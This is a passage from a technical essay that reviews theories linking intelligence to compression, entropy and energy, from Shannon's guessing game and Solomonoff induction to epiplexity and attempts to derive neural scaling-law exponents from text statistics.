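The physics behind the proposal is weaker. Xu and Li assume that changing a system to a distinguishable state requires energy and time whose product is at least a universal constant $\kappa$, measured in joule-seconds. They then derive a form of Landauer's limit by setting the constant to $k_B T \ln 2$, which is in joules and varies with temperature. The resulting formula also sets a minimum energy for recording information without loss, whereas Landauer's limit applies only to erasing it.

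Xu and Li also write that large language models are "rapidly approaching the physical limits" of this process. That is wrong for energy, since an H100 uses hundreds of millions of times $k_B T \ln 2$ per operation.

In *Intelligence is Physical*, Chen, Cambria and colleagues (2025) propose a broader theory, in which intelligence emerges from interactions of energy, matter and information and is not purely formal or symbolic. These interactions occur at nested levels, from simple physical structures up to life, nervous systems and adaptive behaviour. The paper sensibly advises AI designers to consider the energy that computation uses. A model's energy use is easy to measure, but all AI systems are physical and use energy, whether weak or strong, so a forecast would need a formula that relates energy use to capability.

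### The case for defining intelligence first

The best defence of these theories is that a definition can be useful before it predicts anything. Djordjevic argues that researchers can't properly measure how much energy intelligence requires until they agree on which internal structure counts. On this view, a definition succeeds if it clarifies what to measure and suggests tests that could distinguish it from rival definitions.

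Earlier definitions have come with ways to check or measure them. Shannon defined entropy and, in the same paper, showed that it sets the shortest average code length, which anyone could check against an actual code. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles called ARC to measure it. People can disagree with Chollet's definition and still learn something from how a new model scores on the puzzles. Fagan and Djordjevic have not yet provided a comparable test that a laboratory could run on its next model.

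## Compression as a measure of ability

Compression is an older proposed definition of intelligence, and anyone can measure it by counting the bits a model needs to encode a text. Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered prizes for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia, on the premise that compressing well requires intelligence. The evidence that good compression correlates with ability comes mostly from models that have only been pretrained, rather than from the systems people now use.

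### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the piece belonging to the token that actually comes next, divides that piece using the model's probabilities for the following token, and repeats this for each token in the text. The output is a number from the final piece, written in binary.

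Here is how this might go for the three-token text "the cat sat":

| Token | Model's probability | Interval kept | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 bit |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 2.32 bits |
| sat | 0.5 | 0.30 to 0.35 | 1 bit |

The final interval is 0.05 wide, the product of the three probabilities, and $-\log_2 0.05$ is 4.32 bits, the sum of the three surprises. The file is 01010, because binary fractions that begin with those digits run from 0.3125 to 0.34375, all inside the interval, and no four digits would guarantee this. The decoder runs the same model and recovers the text by checking which token's share contains the number, first "the", then "cat", and so on. A worse model that gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.05 and 0.2 would need nine or ten digits.

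Rounding adds less than two bits to the file, however long the text is, so the length of a long file is almost equal to the model's total loss. At Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 nats (2.84 bits) per token, a million tokens fit into about 355 kilobytes, compared with roughly 4.5 megabytes as plain text.

Any compressor also implies a set of predictions. The fewer bits a continuation adds to the file, the higher its implied probability, and each extra bit halves that probability. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* to make gzip, a common file-compression program, fill in the missing halves of photographs. Gzip's attempts were much noisier than Chinchilla's, though neither produced a coherent picture.

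### The entropy of English

In 1951 Shannon tried to measure how far anyone could compress English, using people as the predictors. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes the experiment. Subjects saw part of a text and guessed the next character, from 26 letters and a space, until they got it right. The numbers of guesses are enough to reconstruct the text, because an identical copy of the subject would make the same guesses in the same order. The entropy of English therefore can't exceed the entropy of those numbers. Shannon also derived a lower bound. If $p_k$ is the share of characters that take $k$ guesses, then

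$$\sum_k k\,(p_k - p_{k+1}) \log_2 k \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

If a subject needed one guess for 80 per cent of characters, two for 10 per cent and three for the other 10 per cent, the entropy would be between 0.48 and 0.92 bits per character. Shannon's actual range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits.

The lower bound is valid only if the subject always guesses in the best order. Liu gives the counterexample of a source that alternates between two symbols. Its entropy is zero, but a subject who deliberately guesses wrong first would produce a "lower bound" of 2 bits. The upper bound does not require the subject to guess in the best order.

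In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked subjects to bet on the next character instead. Subjects divided their whole bankroll among the 27 options, and money placed on the correct one paid 27-fold. The bankroll grows faster when the text is more predictable. Since then, most estimates of predictability have come from software.

| Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Guessing game, 1951 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
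| Betting game, 1978 | at most 1.3 |
| Dictionary-based compression, extrapolated to an infinite dictionary, 2002 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Small transformer compressing Hutter's Wikipedia file, 2023 | at most 0.86 |
| Winning Hutter Prize entry, 2024 | at most 0.90 |
| Chinchilla's irreducible loss, original constants | 0.54 |
| Chinchilla's irreducible loss, corrected constants | 0.58 |

The last two rows convert the fitted constant $E$ using Liu's estimate of 4.5 characters per token. They are extrapolations, whereas a compressed file proves that the text needs no more bits than the file contains. The texts also differ, since Shannon's had no capitals or punctuation and the Wikipedia file is full of formatting code. Chinchilla itself compresses the Wikipedia file to about 0.66 bits per character, well below the prize winner's result, but that figure excludes the model's size, and Wikipedia was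 part of the training data.

Compressing data cannot prove that it can't be compressed further. Liu gives the example of the digits of π starting from some point far along. They look random, at 3.32 bits per digit, yet a short program generates them all. A better predictor might likewise find patterns in English that present models treat as noise, so the "irreducible" loss is irreducible only for the kind of model researchers fitted.

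Liu also cites a 2022 experiment that seems to show GPT-3 predicting text better than people do. But GPT-3 was much worse than educated adults at mathematics and programming, so average next-token loss apparently doesn't explain the difference in ability.

### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out what a perfect general-purpose predictor would do. It would consider every predictor $q$ that anyone could write as a program and weight each by its length in bits, $\ell(q)$:

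$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that predictor $q$ gives to the sequence $x$. Suppose there are only two predictors, a 5-bit program that treats every symbol as a coin toss and a 15-bit program that predicts strict alternation. The coin program starts with 1,024 times the weight of the alternating program. If the sequence is 010101…, the coin program's weight halves with each symbol, so the two weights are equal after 10 symbols, and after 20 the alternating program has 1,024 times the coin program's weight.

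The guarantee takes two lines to prove. Every term in the sum is positive, so $S(x)$ is at least as large as any one of them, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

The left side is Solomonoff's total code length for the sequence. It exceeds any rival's code length by at most the length of the rival's program, however long the sequence gets. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, Solomonoff's predictor uses at most 1,000 more bits than that program, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols. For binary data, a standard inequality then implies that the expected sum of squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell(q)\ln 2$, or about 347 in this case.

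However, no computer can calculate $S$, because some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify them all. A machine that tried every program in parallel would keep finding shorter descriptions of the data, but we could never be sure that it had found the shortest. The guarantee is also weak for something as complicated as English. If the shortest good program for English is a trillion bits long, the bound allows a trillion bits of waste, so it is of little use for any text that isn't much longer than that.

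Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. Their 2007 definition of the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that simulates it. An agent scores well by earning rewards in many environments, with simple ones counting most.

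This measure is also uncomputable, because nobody can calculate $K$ in general and there are infinitely many environments to test. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Much of the score therefore depends on very simple environments, and the choice of programming language determines which environments are simple. To get a number, a researcher has to replace the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and choose the weights, which produces something very similar to an ordinary benchmark average.

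### Compression and benchmark scores

Delétang and colleagues tested how well a model trained on one kind of data compresses other kinds. They gave Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained on text, a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
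|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| Specialised format (PNG for images, FLAC for speech) | – | 58.5 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

(The paper's summary gives 43.4 and 16.4 per cent for Chinchilla on images and speech, which doesn't match its own table. Chinchilla beats the specialised formats on either set of figures.)

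Chinchilla does this by learning the statistics of each piece as it reads. The small transformer can't, and its output for images is more than twice the size of the originals. So training a large model to predict text also gave it some general ability to find patterns. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which is far too much to be practical for compressing a single file. Including them in the compressed size matters for sending files, but much less for judging what the model can do.

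Zip programs compress text too, and nobody thinks they understand it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even a zip program is sensitive to some structure, and that the predictive power a compressor gets from that structure is what matters. That seems right, but it means that the size of the compressed file alone doesn't show what the compressor understands.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how compression relates to task performance in 31 public language models from many organisations, using 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They compared benchmark scores with how well each model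 compressed this text, measured in bits per character. This is a fairer measure than loss per token because models split text into tokens of different sizes.

The correlation between a model's average score and its average bits per character was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the scores to within about 3 percentage points. Within each area the correlation was around −0.95. The relationship held across different architectures, tokenizers and training data, even though a small change in the wording of a question can move a score by several points. Around 3 million characters of text were enough for a stable result.

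The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) argues that code needs separate study because its strict syntax and formally defined abstractions have no close equivalent in ordinary language.

Three Qwen models from Alibaba did much better at mathematics than expected from their compression, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit after finding signs that their pretraining data included benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models also did better than expected, possibly because their private training data resembled the tests. Excluding contaminated scores was reasonable, but these exceptions suggest that training a model on material close to the tasks can raise its scores without a matching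 gain in compression. And since bigger models trained on more data improve at both compression and the tasks, the correlation doesn't show that better compression produces the ability.

Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have only been pretrained, because a fine-tuned model predicts replies to questions instead of arbitrary text. That restriction matters far more now than it did in 2024, because companies now put their leading models through a great deal of outcome-based reinforcement learning. Two copies of a base model given different amounts of this training have the same base compression score, but they may differ enormously in mathematics or programming. Measuring the finished models instead doesn't obviously help, since reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and may make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

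How well a base model compresses text could still indicate how much it will gain from later training. Huang and colleagues mention early evidence of this from mathematics, but only for the LLaMA family. The near-linear relation is therefore well supported for base models up to early 2024, but it may not hold for the heavily trained models of 2025 and 2026.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

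A more direct test is to use compression to solve problems. Liao and Gu (2025) tried this in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, using the ARC puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then complete another pair using the same rule.

For each puzzle, the program CompressARC trains a new network of about 76,000 parameters from scratch. The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training minimises the sum of two code lengths: the bits needed to specify the network's input, and the bits needed to correct its output where it differs from the visible grids. The missing grid is unconstrained. The hope is that the shortest description of the visible grids relies on the true rule, and so fills in the missing one correctly.

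This sometimes works very well. In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. When Liao and Gu looked inside the trained input, they found the rule stored much as a person would write it, as a table matching four colours to four directions, along with the positions of the dividing lines.

CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles, with about 20 minutes and two guesses for each. A standard image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was attempting, solved 0.75 per cent. But Liao and Gu had designed CompressARC's network specifically for ARC, using the training puzzles to guide their choices. The network treats rotations, reflections and swapped colours as equivalent, and it has built-in operations such as shifting a pattern by one pixel. Measuring how much of the gain comes from compression would require training the same network without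 the compression objective.

The code length that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's own parameters, which the theory would count. Four pairs of 10-by-10 grids in ten colours hold at most about 2,700 bits, so the network's 76,000 parameters could easily store the entire puzzle. CompressARC therefore only loosely approximates the shortest program, and the network's design probably accounts for much of its performance.

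Pretraining produces much higher scores than CompressARC. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent on this version of ARC in December 2024, a year before Liao and Gu's paper, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish newer models. Even a brute-force search through possible rules, with no learning, scored 40 per cent on another set of ARC puzzles. Still, CompressARC shows that a learner can get something useful from two or three examples by describing them briefly.

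### Noise, structure and limited compute

A deeper problem with using Shannon's theory to measure learning is that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and doesn't separate patterns from noise. A gigabyte of coin tosses has a higher entropy than a gigabyte of textbooks, but a model can learn nothing from the coin tosses.

Shannon entropy can also understate how much information an observer with realistic computing power would find in data, which is just as serious an error. A secure random-number generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte of output. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it, yet to any such observer it looks like eight billion random bits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the training algorithm fit into a short program,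 so in Shannon's terms the process created almost no information, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play chess at a superhuman level.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply by building a limit on computation into the definition. They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one with the shortest total description:

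$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The first term, $|P|$, is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the length of the data when the program encodes it. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes their sum, $|P^{*}|$. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much computing power. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern has little epiplexity and little time-bounded entropy. Data has high epiplexity when a long program shortens the encoding by more than the program's extra length. Takahashi and Hayashi note that epiplexity, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't require anyone to specify a reward.

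Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with rows of 64 black or white cells, in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own colour and its neighbours'. They gave language models the starting row and trained them to predict the row after 48 updates. The starting row fully determines the answer, so the Shannon entropy is zero for every rule, but the training loss behaved differently under each. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once. Under rule 30, which is chaotic, it never fell. Under rule 54, which produces complex moving shapes, it fell slowly throughout training, and only this rule of the three had high epiplexity.

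The order of the data also matters, although Shannon's total is the same in any order. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with either the moves or the final position written first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder than the reverse, so the position-first format had a higher loss, but it also had more epiplexity. After further training, both groups of models were equally good at chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging who was winning, despite their higher loss.

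### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. The simpler method, prequential coding, needs only a record of the loss during training. It takes the loss on each token when that token first appeared in training, subtracts the finished model's loss, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If a model averages 5 bits per token over its first billion tokens, 4 over the second billion and 3 over the third, and finishes at 3, the estimate is 2 billion + 1 billion + 0, or 3 billion bits.

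For text that follows the Chinchilla formula, with enough compute that model size is not a constraint, the area is $\tfrac{\beta}{1-\beta} B D^{1-\beta}$ nats. With the corrected constants, a trillion tokens contain about 7 × 10¹⁰ bits (9 gigabytes) of learnable structure and about 40 times as much unpredictable detail.

This method gives only a rough estimate. A badly tuned training run also learns slowly, which enlarges the area even though the data haven't changed, so experimenters have to tune each run carefully. Requential coding, a more rigorous alternative, trains a student model on text that a teacher model generates. At each step it adds the KL divergence between the two, which is the number of bits needed to steer the student. This gives an actual code for the trained student, but it takes 2 to 10 times as long. The rough estimates are usually several times larger, though the two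 methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

Web text had the most epiplexity by the requential method, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was effectively random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. This ranking fits the observation that pretraining on text gives models much broader abilities than pretraining on images. But researchers already knew that, so the ranking offers an explanation rather than a prediction. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for real text.

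### Choosing training data

Epiplexity would be more useful if it could help developers choose training data. The first evidence that it might came from ADO, an existing method that shifts training towards the kinds of data whose loss is falling fastest. Finzi and colleagues looked back at the 1.3-billion-parameter models in the original ADO study, which two of them had co-written. The models were trained on the Pile, a widely used text collection. ADO had produced higher epiplexity and better task scores than ordinary sampling, although its designers weren't aiming at either.

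Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original paper, ran the first direct test in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a separate small model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average task score. With only five data points, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.99.

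They then built a selector that forecasts during training which data source will add the most epiplexity and draws more data from it. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on ten tasks was 43.3 per cent with the new selector, 42.8 per cent with ADO and 42.2 per cent with no selection. For models a tenth of the size, the new selector and ADO scored almost the same. The gain at the larger size was consistent across three runs, but it was half a percentage point over the best alternative, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

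Su and colleagues also found that the Pile is a poor dataset for testing such selection methods. A model trained only on its largest part, a collection of web pages, beat one trained with ADO, and differences between methods mostly reflected how many of those pages each one chose. This makes the earlier result for ADO less convincing as evidence for epiplexity. Su and colleagues ran their own comparison on a more balanced dataset.

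More structure is not necessarily more useful, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity guarantees nothing about any particular task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove a version of this for a simplified formula that approximates epiplexity. They construct two representations of the same images that get identical scores, even though a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly using one and no better than chance using the other.

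In a final experiment, Su and colleagues had one copy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generate training text for another. They rewarded the generator for raising the second copy's epiplexity. After this training, the second copy's loss on real web text rose by about 0.10 nats per token. Yet when they fine-tuned it on seven language tasks, its average score was 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. Most of that gain didn't depend on the epiplexity reward, since training on text from an unrewarded generator brought the score to 76.0. In both cases, the model compressed ordinary text less well than the original but performed better on the tasks after fine-tuning.

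## Predicting scaling exponents from the statistics of text

Researchers estimate epiplexity from a loss curve, so they have to train a model first. A more ambitious approach would use measurements of the text itself to predict how fast the loss will fall. Until recently, nobody could do this for real text, and no theory explained why the fitted value of Chinchilla's data exponent (the $\beta$ in its scaling law) is 0.366.

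*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for the data exponent that depends on two measurable properties of text. Its predictions match small training runs well, but there are reasons to doubt they hold for large ones.

### How more text unlocks more context

A token is easier to predict if you have seen more of what came before it. Let $H_n$ be the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it falls towards a floor $H_\infty$, the entropy rate, as a power law:

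$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

They also assume that tokens are less correlated the farther apart they are. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, they measure how often one appears exactly $n$ places after the other, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. With their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, this gives a table of 67 million numbers for each distance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the table (its largest singular value) falls as $n^{-\beta}$. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Chinchilla formula.

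Suppose that "dragon" makes "castle" slightly more likely 20 tokens later. A model can learn this only if the effect stands out from the coincidences in its training text. As in an opinion poll, the random error in a frequency measured from $P$ tokens is proportional to $1/\sqrt{P}$. Correlations at distance $n$ are therefore detectable only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than some multiple of $1/\sqrt{P}$, which limits the usable context to

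$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model predicts about as well as possible from the usable context and learns nothing from earlier tokens, its loss is roughly the entropy at $n^*$:

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto n^*(P)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The data exponent is thus $\gamma/(2\beta)$. The formula gives the slope of the loss curve but not its height, because the constants of proportionality are unknown.

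The derivation requires the model to learn quickly within its usable context. If the avoidable error within that context falls only as $P^{-\delta}$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, the data exponent is $\delta$ rather than $\gamma/(2\beta)$. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks and other simple learners, but not in deep networks such as language models.

### Predictions and training runs

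Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). They trained models from scratch on different amounts of each. To make sure that only the amount of text limited the loss, they checked that larger models did no better. Their standard model was built like GPT-2 and had about 98 million parameters, and the largest of this type had 600 million.

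| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ (entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ (correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first five points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, longest stretch fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, especially since nobody adjusted the prediction to match the loss curves. On TinyStories, however, the measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes more data, and by the end most of its range is below the prediction.

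With an exponent of 0.185, loss falls very slowly as training text increases. To halve the excess loss (the part above the floor), a model trained on TinyStories would need about 8.4 times as much usable context, which takes about 42 times as much text. For WikiText, it would need about 137 times as much text, with a range of 65 to 390 given the uncertainty in the exponent. Chinchilla's corrected exponent implies a factor of only 6.6.

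The theory also predicts the loss at each position in the context. If loss is plotted against the amount of training data, the curve for tokens with 32 tokens before them should have the same shape as the curve for tokens with 8 before them, but shifted to 11.5 times as much data and scaled down to 64 per cent of the height. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled their curves in this way, the curves fell almost exactly on top of one another. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the match between exponents, because many theories could produce a slope of about 0.185, but few would predict how dozens of curves line up.

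The one exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues play this down because the model's overall loss still fell at the predicted rate. But a $\beta$ of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, which doesn't match the training runs, so the two tests give different values of $\beta$ for this model.

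### Is the prediction really independent?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe the formula as having no free parameters. That is clearly right for $\beta$, which comes from counting tokens, but less clear for $\gamma$. Nobody can measure $H_n$ by counting beyond very small $n$, because almost every long sequence of tokens occurs only once. To estimate $\gamma$, they therefore measured how the loss of the model trained on the most text fell as the number of preceding tokens grew.

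Both $\gamma$ and the measured exponent come from the losses of trained models, but $\gamma$ describes how loss changes with context length at a fixed amount of data, while the measured exponent describes how loss changes with the amount of data. They therefore need not be related by a factor of $2\beta$. However, a forecaster would have to train a good model on the text before using the formula, which removes much of the benefit of having a theory.

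Different architectures gave similar values of $\gamma$, which is the best evidence that it is a property of the text and not of the model. These included Mamba, which isn't a transformer, and infini-gram, which isn't a neural network and predicts by looking up matching passages. An older study that used compression software on other texts, mostly news articles, found a $\gamma$ of 0.23. With WikiText's $\beta$, that would give a data exponent of 0.122, still within the predicted range.

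The predicted exponent also depends on which points are fitted. The WikiText value of $\gamma$ comes from a fit to only three points, because the losses at longer contexts were still falling as the amount of data grew. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used the first, since the usable context in their experiments was within that range. This is reasonable, but the formula therefore needs a different $\beta$ for larger training runs.

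### Hilberg's hypothesis and longer contexts

The assumption about entropy is older than language models. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg reexamined Shannon's guessing experiments, which covered contexts of up to about 100 letters, and proposed that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length $n$. A text four times as long would contain only twice as much information. The entropy per letter would fall toward zero as $n^{-1/2}$, so there would be no irreducible loss.

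Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, gives a modern version of Hilberg's hypothesis in which the entropy per token can level off at a floor, $H_\infty$. The entropy of $t$ tokens is $H_\infty t$ plus a term that grows as $t^{1-\gamma}$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the entropy per token approaches the floor as $t^{-\gamma}$, which is the power law that Cagnetta and colleagues assume. Hilberg's guess corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$, but estimates made with compression software put $\gamma$ at about 0.2 in a wide range of languages.

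Cagnetta and colleagues could test the assumption only at short range, since the usable context in their experiments reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, studied much longer ranges. They measured how well four existing language models predicted short passages from 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, all very long. They repeatedly doubled the amount of preceding text the models could see and recorded how much the loss fell each time.

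With this method, the unknown floor cancels out. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, each doubling of the context length should lower the loss by 81 per cent as much as the previous doubling did. Lufkin and colleagues found that the gains did shrink as a power law over three orders of magnitude of context length, with $\gamma$ between 0.27 and 0.38. The loss was still falling at the longest contexts they tried. Shuffling blocks of the earlier text made it less useful, so the models were using its order as well as its vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, likewise found that order within distant passages still helps prediction, although its contribution falls faster with distance than the passages' total influence.

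These results strongly support one of the formula's two assumptions and cover far longer contexts than the original tests, but they come with two complications.

The measured value of $\gamma$ depends somewhat on the model used to measure it. On the same books, Llama 3.1 gave 0.29 with 8 billion parameters and 0.36 with 70 billion. If $\beta$ is 0.9, those values imply data exponents of 0.16 and 0.20. Halving the excess loss would take about 74 times as much data with the first exponent and 32 times as much with the second.

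The other complication is that computer code and formal proofs don't follow the power law. For code, each doubling of the context helped about equally up to roughly a thousand characters, and less after that. For proofs written in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, the gain from each doubling rose up to a few hundred characters, then fell. Code and mathematics are among the subjects where AI has advanced most, so a theory that covers only prose leaves out much of what forecasters care about.

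Nobody seems to have tested the complete formula at a larger scale. As a rough extrapolation, if 300 million training tokens let a model use 30 tokens of context, and $\beta$ stays at 0.9, then ten trillion would let it use about 10,000. That isn't absurd, since the models Lufkin and colleagues used benefited from contexts of at least about 15,000 tokens. But the estimate assumes that correlations keep weakening at the same rate, which they don't do in WikiText.

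### The missing floor

The formula describes the excess loss, $L - H_\infty$, but in their main tests Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of $L$, without subtracting a floor. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show that leaving out the floor nearly halved the estimated size exponent for the Pythia models, and they warn that in practice the error can exceed a factor of two.

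In Chinchilla's formula, for example, the corrected data exponent is 0.366. But if one measures the slope of the total loss for a very large model without subtracting the floor, it is 0.21 at 100 million tokens and 0.13 at a billion. Cagnetta and colleagues found similar slopes with data sets of about that size. So a measured slope of 0.14 or 0.19 is compatible with a true exponent about twice as large.

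The test is still useful. According to the theory, the loss after training on $P$ tokens is about equal to the entropy at the usable context. If the entropy looks straight on a log-log plot over some range, the loss should too over the corresponding range, with its slope divided by $2\beta$. This prediction holds with or without a floor, and it matches what the experiments found. But the result only describes slopes over a limited range, so one can't safely use it to predict the loss of a model trained on ten thousand times as much text. The 42-fold figure is also too pessimistic if the true exponent is higher.

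Cagnetta and colleagues did subtract a floor when they checked the assumption of fast learning. For tokens with up to 12 tokens before them, they found that the error within the usable context fell faster than the formula's overall rate, as the theory requires. But subtracting a floor raises an exponent, and they compared these exponents with a prediction calculated without subtracting a floor. The check would be more convincing if they had subtracted a floor in both cases or in neither.

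The floor can't explain the whole gap, either. The values of $\gamma$ from Lufkin and colleagues avoid this problem, and with a $\beta$ of 0.9 they imply a data exponent of 0.15 to 0.21 for the excess loss itself, still far below Chinchilla's 0.366. To match it, $\beta$ would have to be between 0.37 and 0.52 at long distances. Researchers could check this by counting tokens in a large web corpus, without training a model.

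The measured exponent that these predictions are compared with is also uncertain. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, the data exponent averaged 0.41 and mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. They also trained small transformers with a context of only 100 tokens on web text and measured an exponent of 0.51.

### Word frequencies

Dębowski derives scaling laws from Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $k$-th most common word in a text is roughly proportional to $1/k$. If frequencies fall slightly faster than $1/k$, the number of different words grows as a power of the text's length, a relationship known as Heaps' law. Dębowski then shows that Heaps' law can lead to Hilberg's hypothesis, which can in turn lead to a neural scaling law.

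A toy model called the Santa Fe process illustrates the argument. Its text consists of statements that each answer a numbered yes-or-no question. Some questions come up far more often than others, following Zipf's law. The first time a question appears, its answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but a reader who remembers it can predict it from then on. If the number of different questions grows as $t^{0.8}$, where $t$ is the length of the text, ten times as much text covers only 6.3 times as many questions, and new ones turn up 37 per cent less often. The excess loss therefore falls as $t^{-0.2}$. A model with limited memory does best to store the answers to the most common questions, and its excess loss then falls as the number of parameters to the power of −0.25.

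Those figures are well below Chinchilla's 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters, but above the 0.095 and 0.076 that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020 without a floor on the loss. Dębowski thinks a theoretical derivation probably can't account for all the variation in measured exponents. Heaps' law, the derivation's starting point, is also only approximately a power law. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a theory of randomly generated grammars with real text and finds that the Heaps exponent declines in both as the text gets longer.

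In Dębowski's Santa Fe process, reading a text as context is equivalent to training on it, so the data exponent is $\gamma$. Cagnetta and colleagues divide $\gamma$ by $2\beta$ because a real model also has to learn which distant tokens matter. From the same measurement of TinyStories, Dębowski's version predicts 0.325 and theirs predicts 0.185, and the training runs support theirs. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.366 instead supports Dębowski's version, since it falls within the range of $\gamma$ values from Lufkin and colleagues, 0.27 to 0.38. That may be a coincidence, because Chinchilla was trained on a different mixture of text.

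Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, also start from Zipf's law. They derive exactly how the loss falls with width in a model that predicts each token from the one before it, and their curves closely match experiments on two collections of real text. Exact results rarely agree with real data like this, but the model is far simpler than any useful language model.

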